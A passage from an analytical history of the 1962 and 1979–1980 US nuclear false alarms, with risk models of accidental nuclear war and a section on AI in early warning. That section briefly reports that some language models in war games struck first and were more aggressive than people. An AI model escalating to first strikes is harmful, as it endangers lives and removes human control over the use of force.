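- NORAD's formal report on 3 June, at 29 minutes, came 9 minutes too late.

The last figure looks worse than it was, because all the command posts had rejected the data well before then and nobody was waiting for NORAD's formal answer to decide whether to launch. Still, a President who had insisted on having that answer first would not have got it in time.

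The margin was much smaller for submarine missiles, and the displays in November and on 3 June both showed about 200 of them. In the mid-1970s these missiles could destroy bombers, command posts and Washington, though they were not accurate enough to threaten the silos. If the shortest flight took 15 minutes, six minutes of checking would have used more than a third of that time. Coastal radars like the one at Mount Hebo gave only three to seven minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive.

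A Pentagon study from mid-1981 included a scenario in which only 3.5 minutes passed between the first missile leaving the water and attacks on the command and communications systems. The study concluded that no combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send out the order in that time. In November 1979, the officers would have had doubts about the warning within 3.5 minutes, but they probably would not yet have concluded that it was false.

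The officers judged fast enough for an ICBM alarm but only barely fast enough for a submarine-missile alarm. Bomber crews were not supposed to wait for that judgment. SAC sent them to their aircraft two minutes into both June alarms, about a minute before NORAD's denials.

### Where the contrary evidence came from

In 1979 and 1980, SAC and the NMCC had direct sensor feeds that did not pass through the faulty equipment. These feeds were therefore independent of the fault that created the false attack, so it could not also create a false confirmation through them.

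When a sensor detects no missiles, that is good evidence that there are none only if people know the sensor is working. A radar that is broken, or that an enemy has just destroyed, also detects nothing. Brown reported that the sensors were operating normally in November, and the Pentagon reported the same about 3 June in its fact sheet of 4 June, published by the National Security Archive.

This was only partly human judgment, because the officers compared one machine with another and the second machine supplied the crucial fact. Without it, they would have had to ask whether the attack looked plausible. That test would have worked well on the random numbers of 3 June but would have been nearly useless on November's realistic simulation.

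But the comparison still needed a person. The officers knew which display to distrust, and the equipment did not do that for them.

NORAD's staff had no second sensor to consult at the time of the Thule alarm. They could see that the system had predicted no impacts, but that result came from the same radars and computer as the alarm. The two results were independent only in that they used different calculations.

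That was enough for the Moon, but it was a fragile check. If one of the satellites that later set off alarms at Thule had had a path that looked enough like a missile's to produce an impact prediction, NORAD's staff could only have telephoned Greenland, where the people answering would have been looking at the same radar.

### When the sensor was wrong

The direct feeds could reveal a fault at NORAD but were little help when a sensor itself was faulty, because they passed on the sensor's errors along with its correct reports.

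The false warning from PARCS on 21 June 1978 was the easiest case of this kind. Odom told Brzezinski that the NMCC opened a conference at 4:42 p.m. and closed it at 4:49, after NORAD had found a computer mistake in the PARCS system. PARCS reported only to NORAD, at least under the 1980 arrangement, so SAC and the NMCC probably had no direct feed from it. They still had good reason to doubt the warning, because PARCS was last in the order of detection and the earlier sensors should have detected a real attack first, unless they had failed.

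PARCS caused another problem in the late summer or early autumn of 1979. This time it reported a track with "high confidence", and the track was accurate. The Joint Staff's operations directorate later explained that the radar had been following a piece of falling space debris.

The phrase "high confidence" came up again a few weeks later, on Odom's early-morning call of 3 October. One of three West Coast radars, at Mount Hebo, had reported a submarine-launched missile. NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system while Odom counted the four or five minutes left.

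The meaning of NORAD's "high confidence" is not entirely clear. NORAD may have meant that the radar was working and was tracking a real object, which would have been true, since there was a rocket body in orbit. But someone hearing the phrase at four in the morning could easily take it to mean that the missile was real, and Odom used it that way when he described the report to Brzezinski.

Odom wrote that, technically, the duty officer at the NMCC should have made the NUCFLASH call to Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones. No second radar had confirmed the track and the time of impact was passing, so the officer held off.

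This is the best example of human judgment in the history of these alarms. The officer was right to go against a sensor report of a missile, NORAD's assurances about the system, and rules that pointed towards a wider alarm.

The evidence behind the decision was thin. Odom did not record whether the other two radars were in a position to see the object. He also didn't mention the satellites, which should have detected the motor of a real missile and would have been a better check than another radar. The other clue was whether the predicted impact time passed without an impact, and an officer can wait for that only if he can accept the consequences of being wrong. A National Security Archive summary describes those minutes as the time left before the missile struck and set off a cataclysm. That is an overstatement, since the predicted point of impact was about 280 km out to sea. The officer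 could wait because the warning was of one missile heading for open water, but he could not have waited if it had been of two hundred heading for air bases.

Odom was comforted that the White House switchboard worked. It could have connected Brzezinski and Carter instantly, he wrote, but they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

According to the National Security Archive, the American nuclear war plan had included an option to launch the Minuteman missiles under attack since 1 October, two days before the alarm. On 8 October Odom urged Brzezinski to have the option withdrawn, in a White House memorandum, *Launch From Under Attack* (1979). He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough to let us know that our ICBMs are ...", but he was more troubled by the high probability that the Soviets would attack and disable it. The following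 June he was still arguing for forces that could absorb an attack and respond when the President chose, instead of in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

The Archive points out that the November alarm, a month after Odom's first memorandum, showed how valuable the satellites were for disproving a false report. That doesn't really answer Odom, who doubted that the system could confirm a real attack. A system can be good at ruling out an attack and still be poor at confirming one, especially if the system itself is under attack.

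The March 1980 alarm was different because the missiles were real. Soviet submarines had launched them near the Kuril Islands, and one had a threat fan that reached as far as Oregon. Requiring two sensors to agree doesn't prevent this kind of false alarm, because the satellites and radars could both be right about the launch. The only open question was where the missiles were going, and only tracking them in flight could settle that.

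Hart and Goldwater give the date as 15 March and the number of missiles as four, while Odom gives the evening of the 14th and refers to two missiles. The dates agree if the senators used Greenwich time. The counts may differ because Odom had heard only about the two missiles that somebody was tracking on the call.

Hart and Goldwater identify the missiles as SS-N-6s. These had a range of roughly 3,000 km, so the one with the alarming fan could not have reached Oregon, which is more than 6,000 km from the Kurils. The officers could not rely on that limit in the first minutes, because other Soviet submarines carried missiles that could fly far enough.

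Odom was on the line within a minute. He thought the duty officers might have avoided calling the conference, but what he heard persuaded him that calling it had been prudent. The officers quickly sorted out the anomalies on their displays. They did about as well as anyone could ask, although SAC had not waited for them.

These cases support a narrower claim than Brown's. People reliably caught errors that arose between the sensors and the screens. When a sensor was wrong, or correctly detected something that only looked like an attack, they depended on circumstances: the place of PARCS in the sequence, a second radar that detected nothing, a small number of missiles, a few minutes to spare.

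### Rules and judgment in June 1980

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has reconstructed the June alarms from the declassified papers and judges the people involved much more harshly. He argues that the officers gave a great deal of weight to random numbers on a screen even though they had satellite and radar data that showed no attack. In his view, they let the checklist override their judgment far too easily.

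Podvig thinks there should have been no conference on either 3 June or 6 June. He can find no reasonable explanation for the NMCC raising the 3 June call to a threat assessment conference. He also criticizes SAC for sounding its alarm again on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system had been producing false messages, and for keeping the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

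The last complaint is too strict, because missile display conferences were routine and officers whose screens disagree should talk to each other. The 6 June conference is fairly good evidence that the human checks worked, since NORAD answered within ninety seconds.

SAC's second alert is harder to defend, but there is a case for it. SAC's standing instructions had not changed, and an officer who knew about NORAD's software trap might reasonably have thought that a warning which got through it was more likely to be real. However, nobody recorded that SAC's officer reasoned this way, and the numbers were suspiciously like those of three days earlier. SAC was also slow to end the alert, which supports Podvig's argument. NORAD had told SAC that there was no attack, but SAC apparently still preferred to wait until the screen was clear.

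His strongest argument is about the threat assessment conference of 3 June. He thinks the senators were far too generous in explaining that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. NORAD had already assessed the data as false, and telling everyone so did not require a higher level of alarm.

The officer may have found that the procedures gave no clear way to close an incident whose cause was still unknown. Podvig similarly suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the display might have helped. The Joint Chiefs seem to have seen a problem too, because they redefined the conferences after 6 June, according to the NORAD paper on the alarms.

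Hart and Goldwater shared some of this unease about checklists. They doubted that anybody could write one for every situation. They also asked whether the training gave officers the right balance between following the list and using sound judgment, but left the question open. At the time, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was studying the 427M's warning procedures and the weak points in how people and the computers worked together.

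Podvig bases his argument on June 1980, but the Mount Hebo incident is a strong counterexample. The procedure there called for a wider alarm, and the NMCC's officer held back. The difference may lie in the consequences of each step. SAC's officers followed the rule when it required something easy to do and to reverse, while the NMCC's officer set the rule aside when it would have meant waking the Secretary of Defense over one doubtful track. This is roughly how sensible people should treat rules, and it makes the episode of 3 June look more like a lapse than a habit. But the sample is small, and the two decisions at the NMCC support opposite conclusions.

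### The alarms in the debate about artificial intelligence

Podvig examined the events of 1980 to find real cases for the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. He supports requiring a person to approve any decision to use the weapons, but he doesn't think this guarantees much. People already base their decisions on information processed by computers. He thinks the use of AI for some of that processing may matter less than the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it. Officers who have learned to expect a Soviet attack at any minute will have procedures that reflect that expectation, whatever the technology.

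He does see one way AI could make things worse. If SAC's screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a few random numbers, and NORAD's own staff did not know how the system had reached it, a call to NORAD might not have settled anything.

This worry is reasonable, but the June alarms suggest that being able to check the sensors matters more than being able to explain the screen. On 3 June, NORAD could not explain SAC's screen either, but the call was still useful because NORAD could look at the sensors and see that they had detected nothing. If officers could still do this, an AI system that nobody understands would be easier to accept. Without that check, even a system that everybody understands would be dangerous.

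In *那6分钟，人类曾差点毁于核战争……* ("Those six minutes when humanity was nearly destroyed by nuclear war"), the Chinese history column 馒头说 (2026) uses the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to argue that machines must never have the final decision on nuclear weapons. It adds that in war games, some language models have been more aggressive than people and have struck first.

The column relies on the older version of the story, which includes the wrong tape and places Brzezinski's call in November. Its conclusion doesn't depend on those details, but the alarms are an odd argument for it. The President already had the final decision in 1979, and none of the alarms reached him. The separate feeds and the officers who read them protected the country several steps earlier. Giving the President the last word would have been much less reassuring if all his advisers had been looking at the same false display.

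Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that involving a person doesn't remove the dangers of AI weapons. Nearly everyone agrees on keeping a human in the loop, he writes, and the United States and China said in 2024 that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. He thinks people have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American attack was false.

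Petrov is usually said to have reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The American officers of November 1979 could not have used that reasoning, because their screens showed hundreds. In their position, even someone as sensible as Petrov would have needed a second source.

AI might strengthen such checks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that it could improve how early-warning information is processed, verified and presented. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that it could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and speed up escalation. An AI system could reduce the amount of information by merging the satellite and radar reports into a single assessment. But if that assessment replaced the separate feeds, SAC officers would have less to check it against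 than officers had in June 1980.

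## Would the checks have held in a crisis?

When officers dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980, a Soviet attack was very unlikely, so an equipment fault was always the better explanation. They would have lost that advantage in a crisis. Brown and the senators took the officers' success as evidence that the human checks worked. A critic can agree and still doubt that the same people would have done as well during something like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

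### The same warning on a different day

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much the day matters. Let *p* be the chance of an attack that day before any warning, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

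Suppose the system produces three false alarms a year, the upper end of NORAD's own estimate for equipment faults, so *f* is 3/365, or about 0.0082. Suppose also that it detects 99 percent of real attacks. The values of *p* are invented:

- On a calm day, with a one-in-a-million chance of attack, an alarm leaves a chance of about 1 in 8,300 that the attack is real.
- On a day in a severe crisis, with a 1 percent chance of attack, the same alarm leaves a chance of about 55 percent.

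The equipment and the officers are equally good in both cases. An officer who distrusts the display will almost always be right on the calm day, but would be wrong more than half the time in the crisis.

If a second sensor should have detected the attack by now but has detected nothing, and it would miss a real attack only 1 time in 100, the crisis figure falls from 55 percent to about 1 percent. This is the best argument that the checks could have held in a crisis, because separate sensor feeds are just as useful when people are frightened.

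But officers have to know that the second sensor is working, which would be harder in a crisis. If it has failed, the chance of an attack stays at 55 percent. Even a 1 percent chance would be enough reason to start the bombers' engines, though far too low to justify launching missiles.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the checks have the same chance, *q*, of failing in each alarm, and the alarms are independent. The chance of getting through *n* alarms without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest value of *q* that still gives such a record at least a 5 percent chance is

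*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. Here are the limits for three clean records:

| Record without a disaster | Highest failure chance it allows |
|---|---|
| 4 threat assessment conferences, 1979 and 1980 | 53 percent each |
| 147 missile display conferences about possible threats, 1979 to June 1980 | 2 percent each |
| 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war, 1975 to 2012 | 8 percent a year |

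These limits are upper bounds, not estimates. Checks that failed half the time would still have had a 1-in-16 chance of getting through all four threat assessment conferences without disaster, though hardly anyone believes the failure rate was that high. The 2 percent limit is less reassuring than it looks, because the conferences it covers took place about 98 times a year, and at that rate it would allow roughly two disasters annually.

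The last row comes from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They used the figure, 8 percent a year, to check that their own estimates were not absurdly high, but admitted that many readers would think it too high to be a useful test.

Neither set of conferences is a fair sample of what would happen in a crisis. Relations with Moscow were bad, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but neither country had its nuclear forces on the kind of alert they kept in 1962. The same chip caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June, so the conferences were not all independent. Nearly all the display conferences ended with the duty officers, so they tested only the first step. None of the 147 or the four reached the President, so we cannot learn from them how a President would react to a false warning.

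Another method is to start with a range of possible risks and revise it using Bayes' rule. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, revised such a range to account for sixty-six years without a nuclear war and still put the expected probability of one during that period above 50 percent. The figure covers wars that begin with a crisis, an accident or misperception, or the escalation of a conventional war.

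A sceptic could distrust that number because the starting assumption can produce something close to it. Suppose every annual probability of war from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at first. After *n* peaceful years, the chance of at least one war in the next *n* years is *n*/(2*n* + 1). That is 46 percent for 6 years and just under 50 percent for 66, so a much longer record of peace hardly changes the answer. Lundgren's calculation is more elaborate, but any method that starts with so little information will depend heavily on its starting assumption.

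### The alarms of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis offers some direct evidence. American forces were on heightened alert for 30 days from 22 October 1962, and Soviet forces for about as long. The northern radars could not detect missiles from Cuba, so the Air Force improvised a network from three existing radars and called it Falling Leaves.

One radar was a prototype at Moorestown, New Jersey, which the Air Force reassigned from satellite tracking on 24 October. The second, at Laredo, Texas, joined two days later. The third, in Alabama, did not join until 30 October.

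On 26 October, Moorestown detected a Titan II missile launched from Cape Canaveral. It was an American test, and the missile was heading safely out over the Atlantic. Two days later, on the day the two governments reached agreement, the Moorestown operators warned NORAD that a nuclear attack would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. They soon found that a test tape had been simulating the attack.

According to *Attack on Tampa*, a short account from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a satellite appeared on the instruments while the tape was playing. In another version, it appeared later that day as an unidentified track over Georgia. Someone may have merged two incidents, or the versions may describe different satellites. If the first version is right, a real object seemed to support the simulated attack, which would have made the warning much harder to dismiss.

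The officers also had fewer ways to check a warning than their successors in 1979. No infrared satellites were in service, and the Alabama radar was not ready. A missile from western Cuba would have reached Tampa in about six minutes, so waiting for the predicted impact was probably one of the quickest tests available.

Nobody retaliated, and this success is stronger evidence than any of the later ones because it happened in a real crisis. But by the formula above, one success is consistent with a failure chance of up to 95 percent. The warning was also about a single city, so it was easier to wait, as with the supposed missile off Oregon in 1979.

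The crisis also helped cause the false alarm, because it put a prototype radar into a hastily assembled warning network, and somebody ran a test tape on the radar while NORAD was relying on it. This complicates the earlier calculation, which changed the chance of attack but kept the false-alarm rate the same. If a crisis network produces a false alarm every five days, an alarm on a day with a 1 percent chance of attack has about a 5 percent chance of being real, rather than the 55 percent calculated earlier.

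Officers therefore have good reason to doubt a warning from unreliable equipment, provided they know how unreliable it is. On 28 October the Moorestown radar had been watching Cuba for only four days, so nobody could have had much idea how reliable it was.

The National Security Archive notes that the false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, some of which involved NORAD, were virtually unknown for many years. Other false alarms may still be unknown, so any count of them may be too low.

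### What could have coincided in 1979 and 1980

Scott Sagan argued that the later alarms could have been more dangerous in other circumstances. In one of his scenarios, which the National Security Archive summarises, the Soviet Union tests missiles during the false alarm. In another, serious political tension makes defense officials more nervous, and they launch the bombers "or worse".

In the first scenario, the satellites would have detected real launches, so the officers would have lost their best evidence. This scenario was plausible, because the Soviet exercise that Odom reported to Brzezinski in March 1980 had caused a threat assessment conference less than three months before the failed-chip alarms.

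Still, a Soviet test was unlikely to coincide with a false alarm on any particular day. If the Soviets held 55 tests a year, the middle of Brown's range, at random times, and each missile flew for 30 minutes, the chance that one would have been in the air during the 18 minutes of false displays on 3 June was about 55 × 48 / 525,600, or 1 in 200. The officers could also have compared the details, since a test of two or three missiles does not look like an attack by 2,020. Sorting this out would have taken time, though, and in a crisis the Soviets might have been launching more missiles in exercises.

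The second scenario is harder to quantify but more plausible. SAC's crews started their engines in June 1980, when relations with the Soviet Union were bad but not in crisis. During a confrontation, a commander might well have sent the bombers up on the same evidence. Commanders could have called them back, so the greater danger was how the Soviets might have reacted.

### A model of false alarms in a crisis

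Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, tried to model the risk mathematically. They concluded that in a crisis there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless the country adopted launch on warning. They thought both superpowers expected to do so if a crisis became serious enough. Under that assumption, they estimated from NORAD's false-alarm data that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

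The model compares the time officers need to resolve an alarm with the time leaders have to decide. In the version that Barrett and colleagues later adapted, officers resolve most alarms quickly, but a few take a long time. If the average resolution time is *y* minutes, the share still unresolved after *w* minutes is *e*^(−*w*/*y*). A slow missile display conference is only a nuisance in calm times, but in a crisis the model counts one that outlasts the decision time as a serious sign of attack.

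In a similar rough calculation, 149 conferences a year about possible threats, one of the annual figures in the NORAD data, would mean about 12 during a 30-day crisis. Each is assumed to last 3.5 minutes on average.

| Time leaders have to decide | Share of alarms still unresolved | Chance of at least one in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 20.25 minutes | 0.3 percent | 4 percent |
| 10 minutes | 6 percent | 51 percent |
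| 3.25 minutes | 40 percent | 99 percent |

The first and last times are best guesses for American leaders facing ICBMs and submarine missiles. They come from the 1986 model, as reported in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013). The ten-minute row is an invented case between them. The answer varies widely with how long the leaders have, which explains why Wallace and colleagues wanted both sides to dismantle missiles with short flight times.

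False alarms can also overlap, a related danger that Sennott studied separately. If a second alarm starts before officers have resolved the first, it may look like confirmation. With the same figures, two alarms would overlap about once in seven years, so the chance in a 30-day crisis is about 1 percent. But the number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of alarms, so ten times as many alarms would produce a hundred times as many overlaps, or an average of more than one in a 30-day crisis. Convincing overlaps would be much rarer, because to imitate two-sensor confirmation the alarms would also have to come from different kinds of sensor and show roughly the same attack.

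There are reasons to distrust the 50 percent figure. It is the chance of a severe false alarm once a crisis has begun, and a President could still refuse to launch. Barrett and colleagues point out that the 1986 model did not estimate how often crises happen, and that the assumed pattern of resolution times rests more on mathematical reasoning than on data.

The assumption that the alarms were independent is also weak, because the same fault recurred in June 1980. Nobody knows whether officers would resolve alarms faster in a crisis, because senior people would already be at their posts, or more slowly, because they would be more afraid of dismissing a real attack. The data also seem to be incomplete, since they show either no threat assessment conferences or two in each year from 1977 to 1983, but Odom had counted three in 1978 by 21 June.

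Barrett and colleagues tried to account for the missing steps by including the chance of a crisis, with one every 50 years as the most likely rate, and the chance that leaders would decide not to launch. Their median estimate of the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia was 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent.

Crises take up only about half a day of an average year in their model but produce about half of the average risk. That result depends heavily on one assumption. No leader had ever faced a mistaken attack warning of the highest level during a crisis, so they treated every chance of a launch from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The resulting average of 50 percent reflects a lack of evidence about what a leader would do.

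Their comparisons are more useful than their totals. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. Even if those figures are wrong, the risk would probably fall, because officers with more time would have a better chance of finding the error, whatever a President would do if they missed it.

### What launch on warning did to the checks

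Bruce Blair's argument is more worrying than these models because it concerns NORAD's own rules. According to passages that Barrett and colleagues quote from his book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (evidence that the Soviets were preparing for war). Positive signs from any two of these were enough for a high-confidence assessment.

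In a crisis, the intelligence would probably be positive already. Under Blair's version of the rule, a false alarm from one sensor would then be enough for NORAD to express high confidence, even if the other kind of sensor had detected nothing. In the invented example above, a single alarm on a crisis day left a 55 percent chance of a real attack, and a second sensor that detected nothing reduced it to 1 percent. NORAD could have expressed high confidence in both cases.

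It was reasonable to consider intelligence, which affects *p* in Bayes' rule, but a mistake to treat it as equal to sensor data. Signs of Soviet preparations might raise the chance of attack to 1 percent, but detecting missiles in flight is far stronger evidence.

NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor. Blair wrote that in a nuclear crisis, NORAD would therefore count an unexplained outage as a positive sign of attack. In June 1980, officers had relied on the lack of sensor detections to recognize a false alarm. In a crisis, a broken sensor and political tension might together have looked like confirmation of an attack.

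Blair linked the weaker safeguards to the option of launching under attack. This makes sense, because a President who may have to launch within minutes needs an early answer, and the easiest way to get one is to require less evidence. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a launch after both satellites and radars have reported an attack from a launch after only one of them has. They assume that both countries would follow the stricter rule in calm times and the looser one in a crisis, but acknowledge a debate about whether either country had such policies. Some of the uncertainty may be deliberate, since it makes an enemy's planning harder.

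Brown gave the official reply, that people, not sensors, would make the decision. According to an opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defense publication, Blair himself emphasised in 2019 that only the President could order a launch of American ICBMs.

That is a good answer to the fear that a computer or a junior officer could start a war. It does not answer Blair's point about confirmation, because a President with a few minutes to decide would depend on NORAD's assessment. But Blair's evidence is also limited because he described rules for a crisis, and nobody had to apply them to any of the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Officers did not always follow their rules, as the Mount Hebo case shows, and a President could have ignored a high-confidence assessment.

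Launch on warning would be dangerous even with perfect sensors. According to Schaefer, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought it technically workable in 1969 but opposed it. York feared false alarms, but he also feared what launch on warning would lead to if the Soviets made a small or accidental attack. The warning would be correct, but the response could turn one mistaken launch into a full-scale war.

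### When each side reacts to the other

A false alarm might also lead to escalation if the other side could see the response. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, described how this could happen. One side raises its readiness while it checks a false alarm. The other side detects this and raises its own. The first side then takes that reaction as confirmation of the original warning.

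Soviet preparations caused by a false alarm would not be independent evidence of an attack, even if satellites, radars and intelligence all reported them correctly. The matching displays of November 1979 were a simpler version of this problem, because they all showed the same false data.

In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether another false alert could set off a "chain reaction" of this kind. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". The National Security Archive points out that Brown's assurances to Carter did not address the question. Brezhnev's protest after the November alarm had at least shown that Soviet leaders took such errors seriously.

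The alarms of 1979 and 1980 were probably too short to start a chain reaction. SAC stood its crews down within about half an hour in both June 1980 alarms, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed even the November 1979 alarm before newspapers reported it. In a crisis, each side would watch the other more closely and have more forces ready to move, so a reaction could come sooner and look more threatening.

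In the 1980s, the Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike. A few people in a bunker could send the launch orders once several conditions were met, including nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. A false radar or satellite warning would not have met those conditions. Perimeter might have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait, since they could expect retaliation even if an attack killed them. But it left very few people to catch a mistake once the conditions appeared to be met.

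### Opposite lessons from the same breakdown

Near misses are unlikely to settle an existing disagreement about a technology. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) reported experiments in which supporters and opponents of a technology considered the same harmless breakdown. Supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked, and opponents noticed that the breakdown had happened at all. The argument about June 1980 was much the same, with Hart and Goldwater emphasising that people had caught the error and GAO emphasising that the system had produced it.

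This can be bias, but sensible people can also disagree in this way, because a harmless breakdown suggests both that breakdowns are more common than previously thought and that the safeguards are better. The yearly risk is the number of breakdowns per year multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail, so the estimated risk can rise or fall.

Suppose someone starts by treating every chance of failure from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. Under Bayes' rule, one success lowers that average to one third.

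- The first person expected one breakdown a year and still does. The estimated risk falls from 0.5 disasters a year to 0.33.
- The second expected one breakdown in ten years and now expects one every two years. The estimated risk rises from 0.05 disasters a year to 0.17.

After June 1980, someone who had always assumed that warning computers would fail a few times a year could reasonably have felt safer, while someone who had expected the repairs after November 1979 to end such alarms had good reason to feel less safe, even though the officers had caught every one.
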